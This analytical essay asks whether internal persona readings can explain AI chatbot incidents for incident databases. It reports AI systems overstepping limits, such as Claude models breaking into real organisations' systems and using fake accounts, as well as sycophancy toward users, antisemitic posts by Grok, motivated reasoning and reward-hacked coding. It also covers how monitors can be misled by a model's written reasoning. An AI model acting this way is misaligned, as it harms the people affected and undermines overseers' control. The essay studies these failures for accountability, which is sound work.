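A reading might have been more useful for predicting the spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small models on four habits, including mentioning goblins. They trained each habit separately under 15 system prompts, including the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their average under the default prompt. They took this reading at the end of the input, before the model had written anything. The further a prompt moved the activations, the more a habit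 trained under it stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The match with OpenAI's case is imperfect. After training under the Nerdy line, the model mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often under that line than under other prompts, so the habit didn't spread much. It spread far more when Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins under its default prompt and then trained it on goblins again under other prompts, with the average gap falling from 63.5 points to 4.8. This setup is closer to OpenAI's feedback loop, in which the default character may already have picked up the habit. Zhao and colleagues caution that distance can be used to rank prompts by how far a habit is likely to spread, but not to predict how much it will spread.

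### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed this behaviour to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes, including some to user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and described no experiment that removed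 the changes one at a time.

OpenAI could fix the problem without knowing what had caused the incident. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly, then began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback removed all the suspected causes together.

OpenAI reported no persona measurement here either, and persona vectors were not published until that summer. Before the release, the formal tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. A persona measurement showing more sycophancy in the new version than in the old one could have made the testers' vague worry specific.

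A behavioural test could have done the same, for instance by counting how often each version agreed with users who were wrong. Neither test would have identified which training change was responsible. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to train versions without particular changes and compare their readings, their answers or both.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update the night before to the code that supplied Grok's instructions had accidentally added a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

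xAI said it had run "multiple ablations", meaning that it took out parts of the instructions to find which ones mattered. It blamed three passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. In threads that already contained hate speech, xAI said, these instructions led Grok to reinforce it.

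The web page *groks instructies* reposts the full statement, which lists 11 added instructions. One described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for boldly not caring what others think, but xAI did not blame that instruction. A coder guessing from the text might well have picked it as the cause. After deleting the whole set, xAI reran simulated versions of the threads that had caused trouble and said this helped confirm the fix. It published no results from these tests, so outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed.

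Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to other possible causes before xAI's statement came out. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to say it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek also thought Grok's training probably played a role.

xAI maintained that the cause was independent of the language model behind Grok, and that no other services using its models were affected. That is good evidence that the model needed something in its surroundings to set it off. It doesn't show that the model's training was irrelevant, because another model given the same 11 instructions might have ignored the hateful posts.

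xAI reported no persona measurement. A toxic persona reading might have shown that Grok's internal state had changed, but it couldn't have picked out three passages from a list of 11. Removing passages and rerunning the threads was the right way to find them.

A week later, the newer Grok 4 was also calling itself MechaHitler, but for a different reason. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), xAI found that the model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the meme about the earlier incident. To fix this, xAI instructed the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Deleting the old instructions could not have prevented the second incident, because its upstream cause was the output of the first.

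| Episode | Upstream cause given by the developer | Evidence it described | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | A reward that favoured creature words | Word counts and reward scores | Remove the reward and filter the data |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Several training changes, including a reward from user ratings | An early assessment | Restore the previous model |
| Grok, 8 July | Old instructions added by mistake | Reruns with parts of the instructions removed | Delete the instructions |
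| Grok 4's surname | A web search that found a meme | Not described | Tell the model not to trust outside sources about itself |

### Four tests for a persona state

In each of these cases, the developer could choose a repair without knowing the model's internal state. A coder who wants to go further and say that a persona state caused an output needs evidence on four points:

1. The state was present during the event.
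2. It was unusual compared with matched normal conversations.
3. Changing it changed the output.
4. Somebody checked the rival causes.

To show that an internal state was present, the investigator needs a reading from the version of the model involved in the incident, taken on the actual conversation and preferably before the reply begins. Even then, a model can represent something without using it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which is not about personas, describes seven attempts to use a signal about whether an answer would be correct to make answers correct. The steering changed the outputs, but none of the attempts consistently improved success on new questions.

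A reading may also come from the method instead of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to human emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier could still extract some information from its activations about whether film reviews were positive or negative. An investigator can guard against this by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model and checking that the real model gives a much stronger result.

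The same reading can also mean different things in different conversations. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along one direction made a model much more evil when its prompt assigned it an evil character, raising a judge's score from 3.14 to 4.9. When the model was acting as the assistant, the score stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. The direction seems to amplify whichever character is active. A coder who had seen it only in evil characters could easily conclude that it represents evil.

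Many harmless conversations produce unusual readings, so an incident's reading should be compared with readings from normal conversations on the same subject and in the same setting. Lu and colleagues found that therapy-like conversations ordinarily move models away from the assistant character. A low Assistant Axis reading in a conversation about grief should therefore be compared with readings from other conversations about grief, since almost any of them would look abnormal next to coding help.

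Matching can also hide the problem. If an investigator had compared one sycophantic GPT-4o conversation with others from the same week, its reading might have looked normal because the update had changed them all. An investigator who suspects a training fault would do better to compare the conversation with the previous version's answers to the same messages.

The more trait directions an investigator checks, the more will look unusual by chance. If an investigator checks 100 unrelated directions and calls a reading unusual when it falls in the most extreme 5% of normal conversations, about five directions will look unusual in an ordinary conversation. The investigator should choose the directions in advance or set a stricter threshold.

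*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested the effect of changing an internal state by steering a Llama model at seven strengths. It counted the replies that judges labelled as "derailing", which at the strongest setting meant asking the user a string of clarifying questions. The share rose from 0% at the most negative strength through 4%, 16%, 40% (no steering), 50% and 60% to 86% at the most positive. A steady increase like this is more convincing than one change at one strength. Anyone replaying an incident should also check that their copy of the model behaves like the hosted one, as the researchers did. In their check, 48 of 50 unsteered replies received the same label.

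Steering can still mislead, because a large enough push in almost any direction may change what a model writes. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.58 and 7.81 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, differing from the random one by 17.78 to 33.88 points. Without the random control, some of the effect of disturbing the model would have counted as evidence for the chosen direction.

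Random directions work even better when the strength of steering varies with the context. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that, with this method, random directions were competitive with purpose-built ones on six of 11 tasks. A flexible enough procedure can apparently steer a model usefully along a direction that has no particular meaning, so an investigator should give the random-direction control the same flexibility as the real test.

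The size of the steering vector also matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether successful steering recreates a state that the model enters by itself. In one task, translating English into Spanish, the vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the natural change in activations in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. At the natural size, they had little effect. The paper tested two selected tasks that had nothing to do with personas, but the same problem applies to persona steering. If a persona reading rose by 2 units during an incident, and an investigator has to steer by 50 units to reproduce the insults, the test hasn't shown that the original rise mattered.

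Shih and colleagues also report stronger evidence. They trained models to track a state as it changed through a series of moves, then altered that state inside the model. The next step followed from the altered state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on the other, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. This shows clearly that the model was using the new value. Evidence this strong is much harder to get for a persona, because there is no exact rule for what should come next.

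A failed steering test doesn't rule out the persona as the cause either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how a network may have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so if an investigator blocks one, another may take over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions in such cases, which in practice might mean blocking several candidate pathways together.

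There is also a difference between a state that could produce an output and one that did. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) score each latent by multiplying, roughly, how strongly it could raise the probability of a particular reply by how far its activity exceeds its average. Suppose latent A has a sensitivity of 5 but only average activity, while latent B has a sensitivity of 2 and an activity 3 units above average. A scores 5 × 0 = 0 and B scores 2 × 3 = 6. A would be better for steering the model, but B is the more likely cause of the reply.

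The method then subtracts the score for a good reply to the same prompt, which cancels out whatever the two replies have in common. It needs only one model, so it suits incidents where no earlier version is available. The score is an approximation that can be poor when a latent's effect changes sharply with its activity, so the top candidates were checked with steering.

**Rival causes.** A persona state and an output can both result from something else. Grok's added instructions may have moved the model into a hostile character that wrote hostile posts. Or they may simply have led it to copy the tone of the thread, with the reading rising because the posts were hostile. An investigator with the model could separate these possibilities by rerunning a thread in four ways:

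| Old instructions | Persona reading | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Left alone | Hostile posts confirm that the rerun reproduces the incident |
| Absent | Left alone | Normal posts implicate the instructions |
| Present | Held at its normal level | Normal posts suggest that the instructions work through the persona state |
| Absent | Raised to its level in the incident | Hostile posts suggest that the state is enough by itself |

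If Grok stayed hostile with its reading held at the normal level, copying would be the better explanation. The investigator would still need random directions as controls in the last two reruns.

Checking rival explanations can fail because the list is incomplete or because several causes work only in combination. If any two of the changes to GPT-4o were enough to make it sycophantic, removing one at a time might have made no visible difference, and an investigator could have wrongly ruled out all of them.

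Some competing explanations are also internal to the model. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that misaligned models had more activity in misaligned persona latents but less in some others, and that restoring some of the lost activity improved their behaviour. A coder who checked only the toxic persona latent might attribute the incident to a bad persona when the weakening of a good one mattered as much.

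### How much one reading should change a coder's mind

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a coder thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a persona state caused an output. The reading is high in 90% of cases where such a state is the cause and in 30% of cases where it isn't. The coder then learns that the reading was high. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

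The high reading therefore moves the persona explanation from somewhat unlikely to about twice as likely as not. That might justify calling it a potential cause, but not a known one, because there is still a one in three chance that it is wrong. A low reading would have been more decisive, cutting the probability to 0.04 / 0.46, or about 0.09.

The result depends heavily on the 30% figure for other causes. If the reading is high whenever a reply is hostile, whatever the cause, that figure might also be 90%, and the reading would leave the probability at 0.4. Matched comparisons are valuable because they help estimate the figure for other causes, which nobody can work out from the incident alone.

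### The case for labelling the state

The best reason to record an internal state is that it may connect events that otherwise look unrelated. For example, the toxic persona latent links models that Wang and colleagues trained on data as different as insecure code and bad health advice.

More surprisingly, Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that the same latent scored highest in a model that had become broadly misaligned and in another that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they tested in either case. They call it the "provocative" feature because it is most active on heated political argument and makes a model write in an inflammatory style.

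Classifying incidents by their outputs would separate a chatbot that encourages crime from one that agrees with a user's delusions. If both behaviors depend partly on the same latent, a developer could watch for both with one monitor. Nobody has shown that this latent was involved in the GPT-4o episode, but investigators could test whether it was.

When different causes lead to the same internal state, one safeguard may also work against several of them. Lu and colleagues found that activation capping helped both with deliberate jailbreaks and with conversations where nobody was trying to cause trouble, so a developer using it wouldn't have to anticipate every trigger.

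As a safeguard, Zhao and colleagues penalised a model for changing how it answered under its default prompt while they taught it a task under another. When they trained Qwen to mention goblins under a generic assistant prompt, the habit appeared in 39.4% of responses under other prompts without the penalty and 4.5% with it. In a separate experiment on coding problems, the model learned to cheat in 42% to 55% of its answers without the penalty and in at most 0.2% with it, while keeping most of its gains in accuracy. The researchers didn't have to find the flaw in the reward first. These results support protecting the default character more than they support labelling incidents, because the penalty applies to the model's answers and requires no persona reading.

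### The objection that the label restates the output

The strongest argument against a state label is that it may only repeat the output in technical words. If a coder enters "hostile persona state" as the mechanism because a hostile reply produced a high reading, the entry includes a measurement but doesn't explain the reply. The measurement also makes the entry look scientific, which could discourage people from looking further. If OpenAI had stopped at "playful persona" as the explanation for the goblins, it might never have found the reward.

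The four episodes give this objection considerable support. OpenAI would have learned little from the label "sycophantic persona" that users weren't already reporting, and no persona label would have led xAI to the old instructions.

The objection is weaker when a reading gives information that the output doesn't. Zhao and colleagues took their readings before their models had learned the habits, and the readings still helped to predict how far the habits would spread. A label is also informative if it separates events with the same output, and Grok's two MechaHitler episodes would make a good test. In the first, Grok may have taken on a hostile character. In the second, it may have remained an ordinary assistant repeating a bad search result. If the toxic persona reading were high in the first episode and normal in the second, the label would distinguish two events that look alike in a transcript.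 If the reading were high in both because both replies contain the name "MechaHitler", the objection would be right about that measurement.

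## Who can obtain the evidence

To compare Grok's internal readings in its two MechaHitler episodes, an investigator would need both versions of the model, their instructions and the conversations. Most coders have only a news story. Several kinds of evidence fall between these extremes, and usually fewer people can obtain the kinds that support stronger claims about causes.

| Evidence | Who can usually get it | The most it can support |
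|---|---|---|
| News report | Anyone | An output description, plus the developer's public explanation |
| Full transcript | The user, the developer, and anyone they share it with | The order of events and the likely triggers |
| Transcript rerun on an open-weight model | Anyone with a transcript and enough computing power | A plausible mechanism |
| Reading from the model involved | The developer, and outsiders it admits | The presence of an internal state during the incident |
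| Intervention on the model involved | The developer, and outsiders it admits | A cause |

If the chatbot itself runs on an open-weight model, outsiders can also measure it and intervene on it. They still have to find out which version was running during the incident and what instructions the developer had given it.

### News reports and transcripts

A news report can establish that an event happened, roughly what the chatbot wrote, and how the developer explained it. It is a poor source for causes because short accounts tend to give only one. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said near the top that the cause "was not a model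 deciding to break out", then quoted Anthropic on the configuration error. This is accurate but incomplete, because Anthropic also concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A coder who relied on the opening would probably record the configuration error and miss the fault in the models.

Anthropic examined activations from models involved in real events, though these weren't character incidents. The developers in the goblin, GPT-4o and Grok cases did not report examining activations.

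With a full transcript, a coder can see which message came just before a change in the chatbot's manner and whether the change was sudden. If the model reasons in writing before it acts, the developer's copy may include that reasoning, which is useful but can mislead. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran an automated monitor over the transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the written reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. A language model used to code incidents could make the same mistake by accepting a chatbot's account of what it was doing.

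A coder who asked a chatbot one question after an incident would get an answer that depended partly on the question's timing and wording. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this peaked at about 88% early on, later fell almost to zero, and then jumped to about 40% after the long conversation had been compressed for the second time. In another test, the share rose from 13% to 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

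Some of the more informative tests needed only the transcript and a working copy of the right model. For example, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated evidence as real in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. So it could recognise evidence that a system was real, but it rarely did so during the task.

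A coder could adapt this test to a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusion. If the chatbot recognises the user's messages as worrying when shown them one at a time, ignorance is a poor explanation for its behaviour in the conversation. The coder would need access to the same version of the chatbot, but not to its activations.

### Why a substitute model may behave differently

Someone with a transcript but no access to the original model can rerun the conversation on an open-weight model and take persona readings from that model. The internal evidence then comes from a different model than the one involved in the incident.

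Models with different weights can behave very differently when given the same text. Anthropic replayed its incident transcripts on nine of its own models, starting just before a harmful step, and measured how often each model declined to proceed. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time and Claude Opus 5 declined every time. On the transcript of an internal research model, Mythos 5 declined about 38% of the time and Opus 5 almost never did. A coder therefore couldn't correct for the difference by assuming that one model was always more cautious.

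Those results concern single-turn behaviour, not activations. But all nine models came from one company, and an open-weight substitute from another developer could easily differ more. A substitute also has to continue a conversation that another model wrote. If its "hostile" reading rises while it processes Bing Chat's insults, the rise shows how the substitute represents insults, but not necessarily what led Bing Chat to write them.

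Hidden instructions are another obstacle, because a transcript saved by a user normally leaves out the system prompt, and a few missing words can change how the model behaves. When Anthropic reran part of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company's system about 69% of the time. The figure was about 23% after researchers added a banner saying that access was not permitted, and 0% with a more forceful note from the operator. If someone reran Grok's antisemitic threads without the old instructions that xAI had added by mistake, the replies might be normal, and the person might wrongly conclude that the threads would not lead any model to give antisemitic replies.

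The position of an instruction also matters. Anthropic inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 should touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. An investigator therefore needs the whole context in its original order.

Persona measurements from one model don't simply carry over to another either. In the earlier example, the direction from polite to hostile replies was (0.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose a substitute model works in exactly the same way but lists its second and third activations in the opposite order. Its polite average is then (1, 1, 3) and its hostile average is (4, 5, 3). Their projections on the original direction are 3.0 and 4.8, a gap of 1.8, whereas the true gap is 5. Real models differ by much more than the order of their activations, and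 many have activation lists of different lengths, which makes the calculation impossible.

The index numbers of SAE latents transfer even less well. OpenAI's numbering comes from its own search of GPT-4o, so latent #10 in an SAE for Llama could represent something unrelated. An investigator would have to search for a counterpart in the substitute model and test what it does, as Vetter and colleagues did in four open models.

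A rerun can still be worth doing. The order of characters along the Assistant Axis was similar in all three models that Lu and colleagues studied, so some findings generalise. If the same conversation pushed several unrelated models away from their assistant characters, that would make it more plausible that it did the same to the chatbot in the incident. The coder could record this as a potential mechanism and name the models used.

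### What Anthropic read in its own models

A developer can take readings from the model involved in an incident instead of from a substitute. Anthropic did this with two tools, but neither measures personas.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, which trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe activations in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

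Suppose the activations are (5, 2, 5). If the first copy writes "the speaker is insulting the user" and the second reconstructs (4, 2, 5), the squared error is 1. If the first copy writes "the speaker is being polite" and the second reconstructs (1, 3, 1), the squared error is 16 + 1 + 16 = 33. Over many examples, training favours descriptions like the first one.

This process doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and NLAs sometimes make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. They have also released trained NLAs for popular open models, which an outside investigator could use. Each NLA starts from copies of one model, so it may not work on another.

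The template lens, or T-lens, scores a model's activations against single words. For "perhaps", researchers average the activations found just before that word in a large collection of text, then score new activations by their similarity to that average. A high score suggests that something like "perhaps" is active in the model, but doesn't show what the uncertainty is about.

In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model explicitly referred to a simulated environment alongside 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), Anthropic found an NLA signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text didn't raise that possibility. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the NLA description referred to a real one. The T-lens showed elevated words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a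 matched control.

Anthropic also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the descriptions showed stable signs of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Signs counted as stable if they covered at least 10 words or word fragments in at least three of five NLA runs.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Anthropic gives a control for the T-lens result but none for the 19%, so a coder can't tell how often the "real" signal would appear if the model were in a simulation. The word "real" may also mean only that a page loaded and worked. In the 103 answers, Anthropic points out, the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so the NLA may have only described the text, just as a "hostile" reading may only describe a hostile reply.

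A comparison on the internal research model partly addresses this. In that comparison, 210 answers included a statement that the model would not attack a real target, but the model carried on anyway. Ten of them showed stable signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model treated the target as real and stopped, but it doesn't report how many of these there were. If there were only 15, the same rate would produce no signs about half the time.

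Anthropic called the evidence from both tools weak and inconclusive by itself. It placed more trust in the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting those. That seems sensible for now, but Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading a model's outputs and reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also reports a growing need for forensic work on the causes of misbehaviour, and his team at Anthropic has invested significantly in it.

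Unlike an NLA description, a persona reading would give investigators a number they can compare with readings from ordinary conversations. But they can use an NLA without naming a trait in advance. A developer investigating a strange conversation could use an NLA to look for possible internal states and then measure the promising ones with persona vectors.

### What a developer can change

With interventions, a developer can test explanations instead of only finding evidence that fits them. Anthropic edited the incident transcripts, reran the models from the edited point, and checked whether they still took the harmful action.

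Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, so researchers added a registration record showing that the business was several years old. The rate of action against the target fell only from about 69% to 67%. The banner and the note about permission had much larger effects, so the model's behaviour seems to have depended more on whether it thought the attack was authorised than on evidence that the company was real.

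The Mythos 5 results count against the most obvious explanation, that the model mistook a real system for a simulated one. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real system increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. Its belief did have some effect, since the model never continued by its original route when an inserted line stated outright that the system was on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, however, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

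These tests can also mislead. Another Claude model simulated the responses from outside systems, and the reruns began partway through the transcript, so the model may have behaved badly because the earlier part was already bad. The same could happen in a rerun of a hostile conversation, where earlier insults make further ones more likely. An investigator should therefore also rerun the conversation from the beginning.

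Developers can test upstream causes in ways that outsiders can't. Anthropic took a saved copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and continued training it with more exercises that reward respecting limits. The resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

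Even so, Anthropic found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in training, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, as would be expected if the rewards had directly encouraged them. A coder could reasonably mark the missing exercises as a "potential" upstream cause, but marking them as "known" would go further than Anthropic does.

None of the methods Anthropic listed involved steering. Anthropic changed the text that the models read and the data used to train them, but not their activations during the incidents. So it did not test whether the doubts or rationalisations suggested by the NLAs affected behaviour. A developer who wanted to support a persona label would also have to run that test and the other three tests of causation.

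### How the first explanation changed

Anthropic's public explanation changed considerably in less than six weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The incidents were closer to operational failures, and Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of a simulation |
| 31 August | There were also two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task |
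| 9 September | Claude's reasoning was biased towards seeing a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it |

The first explanation relied on what the models had written about their situation. Anthropic later said it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Anthropic's interim account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), was more cautious. It said the models "may have" interpreted evidence in a way that protected their belief, and it listed open questions.

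The number of known incidents also rose, from three to four. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which models had also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained the fourth incident, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. A day after publishing the September assessment, it corrected two details, including how many neighbouring systems one model had entered.

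A coder who had entered a cause on 31 July would probably have chosen "configuration error" or "mistaken belief". The first is still correct but incomplete, and the second now looks doubtful. Early coding is worthwhile if the coder sticks to outputs and enters any explanation from the developer as "potential", with its date. The coder should return to the entry when a fuller account appears. Otherwise the database could preserve an explanation that the developer has abandoned.

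### Checks by outsiders

The developer has the best access to the evidence but also has a stake in the result. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings, so the explanations above are still Anthropic's own.

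An outsider may see good evidence without being able to share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing. If METR investigated a character incident on similar terms, a coder might learn that it agreed with the developer without seeing the readings behind that judgement.

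Reviewers can also have much narrower access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions. A coder who sees "independent review" should check what the reviewers examined and who controlled publication.

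Two investigations of the same event can be more informative than one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) investigated a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people during the institute's own tests. Anthropic published a parallel study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both investigations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. A coder could safely record the behaviour both investigations found, but should leave the reason for the improvement open.

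### What reporting rules require

If developers had to report internal evidence, coders would depend less on what developers chose to publish. Existing rules don't require this, judging by Sidhu and colleagues' comparison of the main laws and proposals.

Many character incidents would fall outside the laws. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged might qualify, but Bing Chat's insults probably would not. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

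The rules and proposals also differ in how much they ask about causes:

| Rule or proposal | What it asks about causes | What it asks about the system |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission template | What went wrong and the likely cause, with definitive root causes left to the final report | Product identifiers and software versions |
| OECD framework | Whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with failures in data, model or system | How people used it, its autonomy, and whether several systems interacted |
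| CSET proposal | Structured categories of cause from the outset | System cards, model cards and datasheets, which document a system and its data |
| Sidhu and colleagues' template | Suspected contributing factors | Model name and version, and optional details of its deployment |

Sidhu and colleagues describe which events a developer must report under SB 53 and how quickly, but they don't describe any question about causes. They mention no requirement in any of these schemes for activations, persona readings or a preserved copy of the model. Their own template has no field for internal measurements, though a developer could describe them under contributing factors. Its instructions for the incident description are to describe observable behaviour and avoid causal explanations, so a coder could take an output description directly from that field.

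Reporting deadlines are short, so a first report filed on time will often contain the developer's first guess at the cause. Under the EU AI Act, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. SB 53 generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic was still revising its account more than a month after its first disclosure. Follow-up reports are therefore more useful for coding causes.

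Sidhu and colleagues also propose that developers log inputs, outputs, settings and model version identifiers, keep dated records of updates, and store both so that tampering can be detected. These logs would help an investigator reconstruct a conversation and its hidden instructions. The logs would also contain private conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping less user data can make an incident harder to trace.

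A version identifier only shows which model to look for. Investigators can't take a persona reading unless somebody still has the weights, and a developer may replace a faulty model within days, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Requiring developers to preserve the weights and system prompt after a serious incident would therefore help coders more than adding a field for persona readings. Investigators could then take a reading months later, even with methods that didn't exist at the time of the incident.

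## Writing the category and testing it on cases

If a developer has saved the weights after an incident and an investigator has taken readings from them, the coder needs somewhere to record the results. A database could add a failure cause called "persona shift" to GMF, or separate causes for shifts that come from training and from conversation. It could instead add an optional field to a category that describes the output, or have coders record the results in free text. Most coders will have only a news story, so a good design also has to keep them from claiming more than the story supports.

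### Four designs

A single "persona shift" cause would be the easiest to add. GMF's set of tags is open, the coder's procedure would stay the same, and a reader could find the Bing Chat and Grok incidents with one search. But coders could apply the label based on a chatbot's tone alone. On the GMF page of the AI Incident Database, even a "potential" cause is one that probably contributed to the failure, and a journalist's description of a conversation isn't enough evidence for that. A coder who looks up earlier chatbot incidents in the retrieval step could then repeat the mistake by treating "persona shift" as a precedent.

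A label of this kind can also become a catch-all. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* applies the label "failure to comply with contextual norms" to 36 of 499 incidents. The label covers any failure to meet users' expectations, and the paper's examples are gibberish and parroting. Anyone using it to find changes of character would also have to sort through software faults.

Separate labels for training and conversation causes would help developers choose a remedy, since a faulty update calls for a rollback and a vulnerable conversation for monitoring or a session limit. They would also match the research, in which the toxic persona latent mainly concerns training and the Assistant Axis mainly concerns conversations. However, these labels name upstream causes, so a coder could assign them without any evidence about the model's internal state. They also leave out Grok's antisemitic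 posts, which xAI blamed on a change to its instructions. And both labels would apply to the model in *Story Imprinting*, which misbehaved only when it had been fine-tuned and the user was rude.

Coders tend to disagree about boundaries like these. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children. Agreement was lowest for categories with no sharp boundary between them, such as improper use and malicious use.

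If evidence about the model's internal state has a separate field, the coder first records that the chatbot left its intended character, which requires only a transcript or quoted output. The record is useful even if nobody has looked inside the model, and the coder never records a description of tone as a mechanism.

The weakness is that the field would usually be empty. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 events involving AI agents but left some fields, including financial loss, out of its analysis because too few sources covered them. The registry also suggests a partial remedy. Every record has the mechanism fields, and coders enter an explicit missing value when the source doesn't settle the question. Readers who see "unknown" can tell that the coder looked and found too little, rather than forgot to fill in the field.

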